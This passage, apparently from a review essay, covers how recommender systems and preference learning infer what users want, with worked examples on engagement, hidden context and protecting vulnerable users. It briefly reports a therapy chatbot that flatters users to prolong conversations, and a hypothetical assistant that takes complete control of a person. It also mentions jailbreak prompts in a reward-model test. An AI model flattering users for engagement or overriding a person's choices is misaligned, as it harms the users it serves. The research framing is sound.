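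The program calculates how probable the observed route is under many combinations of wants, beliefs, impatience and randomness. In one test, a person went to the doughnut shop on two trips and took the long route to the cafe on a third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, although counting choices would suggest a preference for doughnuts, because someone who prefers doughnuts is unlikely to take a detour around a doughnut shop. A version that did not model impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the trip to the cafe only as random.

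Evans and colleagues then showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them chose the cafe. They count this as agreement with the program, but the split was 27 to 23, which could easily be chance. Their other experiments are more persuasive. When 120 people already had evidence that the walker liked the cafe, they rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Without that evidence, people asked to explain the routes more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference for one branch. Some suggested that Beth had set out for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The program gave its three highest scores to the same explanations as people did.

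This shows that an assumption about human error can change the answer, and that the new answer can seem right to other people, but it doesn't establish that the new answer is right. The walkers were fictional, so they had no real preferences to check, and agreement with human judges may only mean that the program's assumptions match theirs. Evans and colleagues say that future work needs more realistic settings and a better standard than human opinion. The program also accounts for only a few kinds of mistake. If a diner always orders whatever is at the top of the menu, a program that doesn't allow for this habit will probably infer that he likes those dishes.

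### A session in two phases

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine what happens when a company ignores one kind of mistake. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping somebody would take the bowl away. In their model the company wants to make its users happy, so whatever goes wrong comes from its theory of what users want, not from greed.

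They suppose that a user has two ways of deciding whether to continue. One is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of her. The other is reflective and looks ahead, but it operates only when impulse doesn't get there first. Four quantities describe the session:

- v is the average value of an item to her while she still wants more.
- W is the value of what she would otherwise do in the time that an item takes.
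- q is the chance, after each item, that she still wants more.
- p is the chance, after each item, that impulse carries her on to the next one, whether or not she wants it.

The session has two phases. In the first, she still wants more, so she continues regardless of impulse. She consumes one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The sum 1 + q + q² + … equals 1/(1 − q), which is the expected length of this phase. Then she has had enough, but she can leave only when impulse lets her. She consumes one unwanted item with probability p, two with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p). Therefore

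expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

She gets v from each item in the first phase and nothing from those in the second, and she gives up W for every item in both. Her expected gain compared with doing something else is

utility = v/(1 − q) − W × expected length

Kleinberg and his co-authors give the same formula for length. They write utility as (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), which is the same quantity with the costs split between the two phases.

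Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. She wants five items on average, and these are worth 10 to her. The rest depends on impulse:

| p | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | – | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 makes her sessions 50% longer and removes three quarters of the benefit. At p = 5/6 she gains nothing from visiting, and above that she is better off not opening the app. A company that tried more and more compulsive videos would see engagement rise to ten items and then drop abruptly to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only p varies, the setting with the highest engagement always gives the user zero utility. They think this may be why people who announce that they are deleting an account are often among its heaviest users.

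The company can't detect the problem from session length alone. Suppose it instead leaves p at 0.5 and finds videos that hold her real interest for longer, so q rises to 0.875. She now wants eight items, and her sessions again last nine items on average, but her utility is 7. The company sees sessions grow from six items to nine in both cases, even though the user is much better off in this case and close to quitting in the other.

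The abrupt departure depends on the assumption that the user is sophisticated, meaning that she knows how an average visit affects her and stays away if it isn't worth it. A naive user might expect to stop after five videos every time. At p = 0.9, each visit would leave her worse off by 4 on average, but she would keep coming back. The company would then never see the fall in engagement from which it might have noticed the harm.

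### When longer sessions are better

A company chooses features of its content, such as topic or length, and these determine p, q and v in ways it can't observe. Kleinberg and his co-authors call the set of combinations of p, q and v available to the company a content manifold. Whether maximising engagement is good or bad for users depends on the manifold.

In the simplest cases, longer sessions are better if content differs only in quality, and worse if it differs only in how compulsive it is. Real content probably differs in both, since a video that is hard to resist is often more enjoyable too. Suppose that v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, with W and q as before. Utility first rises with engagement, from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 when p is about 0.55 and sessions last about six items. It then falls as sessions get longer, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and sessions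 last between 14 and 15 items. A company that tested only mild changes would correctly conclude that engagement and welfare rise together, but would eventually reduce welfare if it continued in the same direction.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for users, there are only two reasons. The most engaging content may be more compulsive, or it may keep people wanting more while giving them less per item. The second reason can apply even without any impulse. Suppose one set of cookery lessons has a value of 3 per video and satisfies people after two videos on average, while another has a value of 1.5 and takes five. If p is 0 and W is 1, the first set gives a utility of 4 and the second gives 2.5, but the second gets more engagement.

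They also show that maximising engagement is nearly harmless when no available content is very compulsive and all of it has roughly the same value per item. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05, all values lie within 0.05 of 2, and the sessions that are best for users average five items, then the user loses at most about 0.6 out of a utility of roughly 5. These conditions might hold for a well-edited encyclopedia, but they seem much less likely to hold for a service with millions of amateur videos, where value varies widely.

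Optimisation may also tend to favour compulsive content. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments because they are more frequent and more alike across people. A system trained to predict behaviour would therefore learn most about impulses. This is plausible, but Lerman offers it as part of a general framework, not as a measured result. Considered habits can also be highly predictable, as when someone plays the same piano album every morning while she works.

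To find out which kind of content it has, a company needs evidence besides session length, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several sources:

- The company can ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also compulsive.
- It can count visitors. As content becomes more compulsive, people with better things to do leave first, while the average session among those who remain keeps growing.
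- It can interrupt the feed with a suggested break. People who still want more will carry on, and people who were watching on impulse have a chance to leave.

Each of these needs its own assumption, for instance that people who leave at a break had already had enough and weren't simply annoyed by it. The model is also theoretical. Kleinberg and his co-authors don't estimate p or q for any real service, and they assume that users' tastes stay fixed, although recommendations may change them. Researchers have used other methods to measure gaps between how people use such services and how they say they want to use them.

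### What it takes to steer the software

Users can respond to bad recommendations by refusing them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how far ahead a user must think for refusing to be worthwhile. It models the interaction as a game in which users first choose a policy for accepting and refusing items, and the software then recommends whatever will produce the most engagement given those policies. Users reflect when deciding whether to accept an item, but how long they then stay depends on impulse.

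One of his examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose each recommendation of calm music is worth 10 to her and each recommendation of the singer is worth 8, but the singer keeps her listening twice as long. Most other listeners want the singer, so the software recommends the singer first. If she refuses, she gets nothing this time. But people who want the singer never refuse, so the software learns that she wants calm music and plays it from then on.

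She gives up 8 now in order to gain 2 on every later recommendation. Let γ be the weight that she puts on each recommendation compared with the one before it. Accepting the singer every time is worth 8/(1 − γ) to her, and refusing once and then getting calm music is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of recommendations she takes into account. She needs a horizon of more than 5. In general, if the better item is worth B and the tempting one is worth A,

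required horizon = B/(B − A)

If her horizon is shorter than this, she accepts the singer every time, and the software never learns that she wanted something else. The horizon she needs is longest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one. If the singer were worth 9.5, she would have to think 20 recommendations ahead, although she would also lose less by giving in. People with unusual preferences are the ones who have to plan ahead, because if enough users shared hers, the software would offer calm music from the start.

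Shirali then adds a button that users can press to show disinterest, at a small cost in effort. Suppose that pressing it costs her 1. The button identifies her as someone who wants calm music, so she no longer has to refuse the singer completely. She does have to refuse about half the time. The singer holds her twice as long, so if she accepted more often than that, the software would still get more listening time from the singer, and it would keep recommending those songs despite knowing that she wants something else. In the first round she now gets half of 8, minus 1 for the button, which is 3 instead of nothing. Her required horizon drops from 5 to 3.5. With L for the ratio of the better item's listening time to the tempting item's (here 1/2) and c for the cost of the button, the formula is

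required horizon = (B + c − A × L)/(B − A)

A button that took no effort to press would reduce the horizon to 3, and one that took an effort of 4 would leave it at 5, so the effort has to be small.

These horizons are probably too optimistic. Shirali assumes that users know exactly what each item is worth to them and that the software knows how every type of user behaves, which is why a single refusal is enough. On a real service, it would presumably take several. Many YouTube users also don't know about the "Not interested" button. Shirali's other examples include a therapy chatbot that keeps conversations going by being affirming, even though this delays progress. Someone who needs therapy may find it hard to give up comfort now for better conversations several sessions later.

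### Inferring motives from a computer screen

A refusal or a button press shows that a person doesn't want something, but not what she is trying to achieve. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to infer motives from ordinary computer use. Their software takes screenshots for several days, and a language model turns them into plain observations. In one example, a researcher asked a chatbot to make a draft more theoretical, then rejected the result as pretentious. The model looks for observations that conflict or recur and proposes a motive to explain them. It infers that the researcher wants to sound sophisticated but worries about seeming inaccessible. It then repeats the process on the motives inferred from different days to find the ones that persist.

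In the first of two tests, nine people rated the depth and accuracy of statements about themselves from −3 to 3. Some statements came from the new method, others from an earlier system that mostly reports facts, such as which timer a person uses while working. People rated the new method's inferred motives as much deeper (1.17 against −0.37) and somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72). Zhao and her co-authors write that depth came without a loss of accuracy, because the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. But with 174 ratings from nine people, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

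The second test is closer to recommendation. Twelve other people rated 140 actions that an AI assistant proposed to take for them. Half the actions were guided by inferred motives and half by facts about the task. On a scale from 1 to 7, the actions guided by motives scored 4.60 for meeting underlying needs, and those guided by facts scored 3.84. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This is encouraging, since a company that measured only immediate usefulness would have found no difference between them.

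But these are opinions about proposals, and nobody followed the participants to see whether they were better off. People also tend to recognise themselves in general statements about character. One participant said a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach one of the conclusions, which could mean that the conclusion was perceptive or that it would have impressed many people. Showing some participants the motives inferred for somebody else would help distinguish the two, but Zhao and colleagues compared the motives only with factual statements.

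One of the errors they report illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The software detected that a man's cooking with friends took time away from his research and presented this as a problem. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that he should cook less. The screenshots could show the conflict, but the language model had added the normative assumption that research mattered more.

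### Is the reflective self the true self?

Kleinberg and colleagues openly make the same kind of assumption. They acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat the reflective set as the real one. Critics can reasonably call this paternalistic. The man watching videos at midnight is an adult enjoying himself, and it isn't obvious why a company should give more weight to what he says at breakfast. People may also claim to prefer mathematics videos to cat videos because it sounds better.

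Evidence suggests that the reflective self is less definite than the model implies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions can also change how people describe their values. There may therefore be several answers to what a person would want on reflection, depending on who helps them reflect.

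Armstrong and Mindermann also imagine an assistant that can either leave a person alone or take complete control of his behaviour, and whose only goal is to satisfy his true wants. If he is less than perfectly rational, the assistant always does better by taking control. They regard this as a warning, and note that their mathematics cannot represent self-determination. An assistant that also valued people making their own choices might leave him alone, but somebody would have to decide how much weight to give those choices.

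We can test part of the objection in the two-phase model. The model gives items watched on impulse no value, which is surely too low. Suppose instead that each is worth x. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the user watches three more of these items, gaining 3x and giving up 3W, so she is worse off whenever x is less than W. Even if she gets some value from her midnight videos, she loses out when they are worth less to her than sleep or whatever else she would have done. Many people would say this about themselves, and some turn on break reminders because of it. But a company can't assume it of everyone, and for someone with a dull evening ahead, x may well exceed W.

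Ranking by engagement counts every item chosen on impulse as a success, so it favours impulse as much as Kleinberg and colleagues' approach favours reflection. Every method of inference involves some such judgement, so the paternalism objection works better against particular ways of acting on an inference than against making one. A company overrules the man if it secretly removes his videos at midnight, but not if it offers him a reminder that he can switch off. Zhao and colleagues' participant could reject the software's inference about his cooking because he could read it. However, optional tools mostly help people who already know their weaknesses. Naive users have the most to gain from these tools but are the least likely to switch them on.

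All of these models identify harm by a conflict within the person, but the woman with an eating disorder may have no such conflict. In the two-phase model, her reading about fasting would have a low p and a high q, just like a satisfied user's reading of excellent content.

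## Models of harm: activities safe for most people and harmful for some

Suppose that the fasting plan is worth +1 to the 98% of people who lose a little weight, and −60 to the 2% who are vulnerable to an eating disorder. The numbers are illustrative, and many people would object to measuring one person's relapse and another person's weight loss in the same units. But a company that recommends the plan to everyone, or to no one, makes a comparison of this kind even if it never writes down the numbers.

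The average effect is

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 60 = −0.22

so recommending the plan to everyone does more harm than good. Now suppose that everyone votes on whether the plan is better than no advice, and that they all vote in their own interest. The plan wins by 98 to 2. If a developer fits Bradley and Terry's formula to these votes, the plan scores ln(0.98/0.02) = ln 49, or about 3.9, above no advice. The result would be the same if the harm were −6 or −6,000, because each vulnerable person would still have one vote.

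Real votes would probably be worse, because the woman with an eating disorder would vote for the plan. If the other vulnerable people did too, the vote would be unanimous and the best-fitting score would be infinite.

### When to recommend the plan

Suppose that the company puts the chance that a particular person is vulnerable at q. Recommending the plan to her is worth (1 − q) × 1 − q × 60 on average, which is positive only if

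q < 1/(1 + 60), or about 1.6%

For any benefit B and harm H, the threshold is B/(B + H). A stranger's chance of harm is 2%, just above the threshold, so the company should not recommend the plan to her, but even weak evidence about her could change the answer.

Suppose that a cue, such as a person's recent searches, flags 80% of vulnerable people and 5% of the others. Among 10,000 people, 200 are vulnerable, and the cue flags 160 of them and 490 of the other 9,800. A flagged person has a 25% chance of being vulnerable, and an unflagged person 0.4%. If the company recommends the plan only to unflagged people, 9,310 of them gain 1 each and 40 lose 60 each, for a total of +6,910. Recommending it to everyone gives −2,200, and recommending it to nobody gives 0.

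The next table shows how the total per 10,000 people changes with the size of the harm and the quality of the cue. The weak cue flags 20% of vulnerable people and 5% of the others, and the cautious cue flags 95% and 30%. The good cue is the same one as above.

| Harm to each vulnerable person | Recommend to all | Weak cue | Good cue | Cautious cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +5,800 | +6,110 | +8,510 | +6,660 |
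| 60 | −2,200 | −290 | +6,910 | +6,260 |
| 300 | −50,200 | −38,690 | −2,690 | +3,860 |

With a harm of 60, using the weak cue is slightly worse than recommending the plan to nobody. At that level of harm, a cue that flags 5% of the people who aren't vulnerable is worth using only if it flags more than about 22% of those who are. With a harm of 300, even the good cue misses too many vulnerable people, and the company does better with the cautious cue, although that cue turns away nearly a third of the people who would have benefited.

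To do any of this, the company needs to know how large the harm is and how common the vulnerability is. It can't learn either from votes, so it would need another source, such as clinical studies.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

The vote fails because it counts how many people prefer the plan and ignores how much each person has at stake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard preference learning has a similar flaw. It defines hidden context as anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the model that learns from it. This includes who the rater is, the rater's passing errors, and which instructions the rater was following.

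The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government aid programme for low-income students. A developer who trains the chatbot on users' ratings teaches it to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users and badly hurts the students who needed the grant to afford college.

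Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, which comes from a well-known voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average share of choices that it wins against the other options. The theorem assumes unlimited data, with every pair of options compared equally often. With two options, the Borda count simply follows the majority. To see what it does with three, add a plan of regular meals that is worth 0.8 to everybody, including vulnerable people:

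| Option | Average effect | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Regular meals | +0.80 | 0.51 |
| No advice | 0 | 0.01 |
| Fasting plan | −0.22 | 0.98 |

The fasting plan has the highest Borda count and the worst average effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that such reversals happen because the count uses only where each person ranks an option. A last-place ranking counts the same whether the person mildly dislikes the option or ends up in hospital because of it.

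They also prove that the Borda ranking agrees with the average when hidden context makes people's reactions vary in the same way for every option. This might be roughly true of a catalogue of comedies, but not here, where reactions to the fasting plan differ by 61 points and reactions to regular meals don't differ at all.

Giving little weight to extreme reactions can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a rule that rewarded intensity would encourage people to exaggerate. But people can manipulate the Borda count too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of research on learned voting rules, lists manipulation and the loss of rare but important preferences among the Borda count's weaknesses.

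Another weakness is that the result depends on how often the company compares each option. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three answers. One type values the answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4, so the second answer has the highest average. But if the third answer's share of the comparisons rises from 2% to 4%, the first answer overtakes the second in the inferred ranking. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't fix this.

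Shirali and colleagues also checked 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using preferences they estimated for groups with different political leanings. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the winner for 136.

### Detecting disagreement

A company could try to detect hidden context before acting on a score. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each option a range of possible values instead of a single score. In one version, each option has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that people choose a over b is

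P(a over b) = Φ((μa − μb)/√(σa² + σb²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single pair of options can't separate the means from the spreads, since a 98% win rate fits a gap of 2 with little spread or a gap of 20 with ten times as much. Many pairs can. An option that divides people wins at similar rates against weak and strong rivals, because the people who dislike it reject it in favour of almost anything.

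The method also estimates how much of the variation in value comes from the options themselves, a figure called r². A low r² suggests that hidden context matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings described earlier. One version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, but only 0.53 when the two sets of ratings were mixed without labels. It therefore detected that information was missing without using the labels.

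They then used the ranges to score answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving an answer it should refuse. A standard model trained on the mixed ratings scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts. A distributional model that scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range did so for only 13.4%, and it was nearly as good at recognising helpful answers (66.2% against 68.2%). The same model did worse than the standard one, at 32.1%, when it scored answers by their averages, so the improvement came from using the bottom of the range.

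A similar rule might flag the fasting plan, because 2% of people are vulnerable and the rule is based on the worst 1% of outcomes. It could miss a harm that affects one person in 200. It also wouldn't measure how bad the harm was. Because the rule detects only disagreement, it would miss the harm if vulnerable people liked the plan as much as everyone else.

### Estimating the average effect

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average effect from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. For example, if the fasting plan's harm were 10 instead of 60, its average effect would be +0.78 instead of −0.22, but people voting in their own interest would vote the same way.

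Shirali and colleagues extend this result to people who choose with some randomness. They also show that a company can partly correct the fit even if it knows only which pairs of judgments came from the same person. Suppose that half of all judgments favour answer A. If everyone chooses at random, two judgments by one person will agree half the time. If half the raters always choose A and the others never do, the two judgments will always agree. The company can therefore use the rate of agreement to estimate how much preferences vary. The correction is approximate, though, and probably works poorly when a few people differ enormously from the rest.

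If every type of user judges every comparison, the company can recover the average exactly by learning only from unanimous verdicts. In a test with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium answers, this raised agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. But unanimity can be extremely rare. Suppose that 49 ordinary people and one vulnerable person judge the fasting plan, with the random errors that Bradley and Terry's formula allows. Any unanimous verdict would almost certainly be the correct one, against the plan. But each ordinary person rejects the plan only 27% of the time, so all 49 would reject it about once in 10²⁸ attempts. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types, any method of this kind that gives the right average must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. They suggest learning a separate score for each type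 and averaging the scores, which takes more resources but uses all the data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, try to recover the average without any information about raters. They first show that the standard fit gives the least weight to people with the strongest preferences. Under some simplifying assumptions, a person's weight is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is her chance of choosing one option over the other. The weight is about 0.20 for someone who chooses it 73% of the time and about 0.001 for someone who chooses it 99.9% of the time.

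The sign estimator, an alternative to the standard method, looks for scores that put as many comparisons as possible in the right order and ignores how large the gaps are. In a test on 200 simulated people, each based on a long interview with a real American, a language model predicted how each person would choose between pairs of chatbot answers. The standard method disagreed with the average preference in about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator in about 8%.

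The sign estimator provably works if preferences are symmetric, meaning that for everyone who likes an option more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount. It also worked in simulations where preferences weren't exactly symmetric, so it tolerates some asymmetry. But preferences for the fasting plan are extremely asymmetric: most people are 1.22 above the average and a few are almost 60 below it. The estimator in effect follows the majority on each pair of options, so it would recommend the plan too.

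*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the time each choice takes as well as the choice itself. It applies the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches the boundary for one of two options. The more strongly she prefers an option, the faster the evidence tends to reach that option's boundary. If the boundaries are the same for everyone, meaning that all raters are equally cautious, choices and response times together are enough to determine the average preference, even when each anonymous rater makes only one choice.

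Echenique and colleagues tested this on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. They compared each method's estimate with the average of the 98 people's separately estimated preferences, using a similarity measure on which 1 is a perfect match. Their method scored about 0.998 and the standard one about 0.994. The improvement is real but small, because the standard method was already close to a perfect match.

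The model predicts implausible response times for a harm as large as the fasting plan's. With the boundary that Echenique and colleagues use in their simulations, someone with 60 at stake decides about 50 times as fast as someone with 1 at stake. If an ordinary person took ten seconds, a vulnerable one would reject the plan in 0.2 seconds, before she could have read it. A woman who wants to fast would accept the plan quickly, and the method would count that as strong evidence for the plan.

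All of these methods estimate an average across people. For the fasting plan, a perfect estimate would be −0.22, so the company would drop the plan and get a total of 0. To get 6,910, it has to know something about each person.

### A guarantee on the average

Some methods limit how often a recommender goes wrong instead of estimating preferences more accurately. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, do this with conformal risk control, a technique for choosing a cut-off from past data. The software recommends only items that score above the cut-off. The company takes n users whose reactions it has already recorded and calculates what share of their recommended items they flagged as unwanted. It then chooses the lowest cut-off for which

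(n/(n + 1)) × observed share + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable share. With 999 users and an α of 1%, the observed share has to be no more than about 0.9%. With only 99 users, it has to be zero. The guarantee is that, on average, no more than α of a new user's recommendations will be unwanted. It holds for any recommender, provided that new users resemble the earlier ones and that raising the cut-off never increases the unwanted share.

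A high cut-off can leave too few items to recommend, so De Toni and colleagues fill the gaps with videos that the user has watched before and didn't flag. They tested removing items with and without this refilling, using records from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, that covered 5,657 users and more than three million viewings. Both versions kept the unwanted share at or below the target, and refilling preserved more of the ranking's quality. But the guarantee failed when they reused old videos without checking whether the user had watched them, because people flagged some of these videos the second time. The test replayed old records, so nobody saw the altered recommendations.

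The guarantee could hold without protecting vulnerable people. If α is 1%, a service could meet it by giving everyone one unwanted item in 100. It could also meet it by giving 98% of people no unwanted items and the other 2% unwanted items half the time. Protection was mildly unequal in the Kuaishou test, where De Toni and colleagues used one cut-off for everybody. At some targets, the cut-off reduced unwanted videos more for people who rarely flag them than for people who often do.

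One proposal is to calculate a separate cut-off for each user who has provided enough data, but most users flag very few videos. In the wider Kuaishou data, the median user watched 4,623 videos in a month, and 60% of users flagged fewer than one video in 1,000, so a typical user would provide four flags at most. Users also don't flag harmful videos that they want to watch. A woman who wants to fast won't flag fasting videos, so they would count as safe for her even if they harm her.

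A company could instead limit the harm to each group. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how far training on preferences can fall short of the best possible average welfare, and notes that even a high average isn't enough for a varied population. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. This method starts from people's reported preferences, so it would not protect someone who reports that she wants to fast.

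In the fasting example, a vulnerable person has a 20% chance of receiving the plan under the good cue, which is an expected loss of 12. If the company limits this expected loss to 3, it has to catch 95% of vulnerable people, as the cautious cue does. Per 10,000 people, the cautious cue protects 30 more vulnerable people than the good cue but denies the plan to 2,450 more people who would have benefited, so the total falls by 650. A stricter rule that put the worst-off first would withhold the plan from everyone unless the cue was perfect. As Shirali and colleagues say, choosing between such rules is a social and policy question as well as a technical one.

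### What protection costs

Even with the good cue, 490 of the 650 people flagged are not vulnerable. False alarms make up a larger share of flags when vulnerability is rarer. If only 0.2% of people were vulnerable, the same cue would flag 16 of them and 499 others, so 97% of its flags would be false alarms.

The arithmetic probably understates the harm of a false alarm by counting only the loss of a mildly useful diet plan. A healthy adult may resent software that hides ordinary diet advice from him because of something he once searched for, and he can't correct the mistake if he doesn't know about it. If the company uses the same flag for exercise, recipes and clothes, he loses choices in all of them.

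Searches, messages, purchases and late-night viewing might help to identify an eating disorder or a gambling addiction, but people didn't provide this data for that purpose. Each flag is a guess about someone's health, and three out of four are wrong. Even if a company creates a list of flagged people to protect them, advertisers could use it to sell them diet pills or bets.

Screening gains 6,910 per 10,000 people, or about 0.69 per person, compared with withholding the plan from everybody. If the average person's dislike of being screened outweighs that gain, dropping the plan would be better. The size of the gain also roughly limits how intrusive screening should be. Few people would hand over their private messages to get a diet tip, but they might accept screening for a medicine that most patients badly need.

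### Asking, warning, withholding and substituting

A company can avoid much of this intrusion by asking people directly. Suppose it asks, before offering the plan, whether the person has ever had an eating disorder, and 60% of vulnerable people and 1% of the others say yes. The total is then +4,902, which is lower than with the good cue but requires no secret inference. Asking is better than withholding the plan as long as more than about 19% of vulnerable people say yes. The main difficulty is that some vulnerable people don't know they are vulnerable, and others will say no because they want the plan. The question also helps only if the software acts on the answer, which chatbots don't always do.

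A warning leaves the decision entirely to the user. If it deters only vulnerable people, it works better than withholding the recommendation once more than about 18% of them heed it. If it also deters a tenth of the people who aren't vulnerable, that threshold rises to about 27%. Warnings suit risks that depend on facts hidden from the recommender but known to the user, who has no wish to ignore them, such as taking a drug that interacts with another. They seem much less effective for people with an eating disorder or an addiction, who may already know the danger and be drawn to the activity anyway.

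Withholding the plan from everyone doesn't require private information or honesty from users. It is the best choice when the harm is very large and no good cue exists, but here it denies 98% of people a benefit they could have had. Withholding the plan only from flagged people recovers most of that benefit but has all the drawbacks of screening.

The company may do best by recommending a safer substitute. The plan of regular meals is worth 0.8 to each person, so recommending it to all 10,000 people gives +8,000. This is more than screening with the good cue gives, and the company doesn't need to know who is vulnerable. Offering fasting to unflagged people and regular meals to flagged ones gives only +7,430. Screening becomes worthwhile if the substitute is worth less than about 0.74, because most people then lose too much by not fasting.

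However, the company has to be right that the substitute is safe. The reused videos on Kuaishou seemed safe because nobody had flagged them the first time. Similarly, a regular-meals plan that asks people to record every calorie might please the office worker but could be as dangerous as fasting for the woman with an eating disorder.

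## Controlled experiments with clicks, votes and rankings

The models above depend on quantities such as how much a high position or an early vote changes what people choose. Researchers can measure these quantities by changing one thing for a randomly chosen group and leaving it alone for everyone else. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every other way, including ways that nobody recorded. If the groups' behavior then differs by more than chance would explain, the change caused the difference.

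### Search results in the wrong order

Joachims (2007) reports experiments in which a few dozen students answered set questions using Google while a camera tracked their eyes. Some students saw the results in Google's order. For others, the researchers swapped the top two results or reversed all ten. Students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked on the first much more, even when the two had been swapped. Attention therefore explains only part of the first result's advantage. The rest probably comes from students' trust in Google's ranking, which the examination model leaves out.

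Students who got the reversed pages looked at more results, clicked less often and clicked further down, so they were responding to the quality of what they read as well as trusting the order of the results.

A click is therefore poor evidence that a page is good, but it can still show that a user preferred one page to another. If a student skips the first two results and clicks on the third, she has probably looked at all three, because people mostly read from the top. We can infer that she preferred the third to the first two. About four in five of these inferences agreed with judges who had compared the pages by hand, which is nearly as often as the judges agreed with one another. Joachims found that such comparisons were reasonably accurate on average, even between results from different searches when a student had reworded the question. The clicked result is always below the skipped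 ones, so the method can only produce evidence against the current order.

The judges assessed only how well each page answered the question. For the search "how to fast", they would presumably have preferred the most detailed plan, regardless of who was asking.

### Early votes

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested whether a single vote changes the votes that follow. Over five months, the researchers randomly gave 101,281 new comments on a social news site an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The next person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and these comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. The artificial downvotes had no lasting effect, because other users voted the comments back up. Upvotes led to herding in some sections of the site, including politics and business, but not in all of them.

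In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger report a different pattern from similar experiments on Reddit. A random upvote raised the final score of posts by about 11% on average but didn't raise the scores of comments. Random downvotes lowered the scores of both. Early votes matter on both sites, but a company can't safely use another site's estimate of how much they matter.

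Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied how this influence affects a whole market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website where 14,341 people, many of them teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site divided the rest among eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. The counts in each world started from zero. If popularity depended only on quality, the same songs should have been the most downloaded in every world.

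Showing download counts made the most popular songs more popular and made it harder to predict which songs those would be. Both effects were stronger when the site also sorted the songs by downloads. Quality still had some influence, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could rank almost anywhere in popularity.

A simple example shows why more votes don't fix this. Two equally good songs each start with one download, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. After many thousands of listeners the shares settle, but they are equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. The first few choices are noise, which never averages out because everybody afterwards partly copies them. A company looking at a million downloads would see a stable and apparently decisive winner.

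Real listeners copy less than this. The music in the experiment was also free, so a poor choice did little harm. People may be more careful when choosing a medicine or an investment, but they may also copy others more, because they find those harder to judge for themselves.

### Use that people try to limit

Votes and downloads at least record a decision, but people may spend much of their time on their phones without making one. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, tried to separate two reasons why someone might use an app more than she would like. One is habit, meaning that using the app today makes her want to use it more tomorrow. The other is a lack of self-control, meaning that she uses it more in the moment than she would have chosen in advance.

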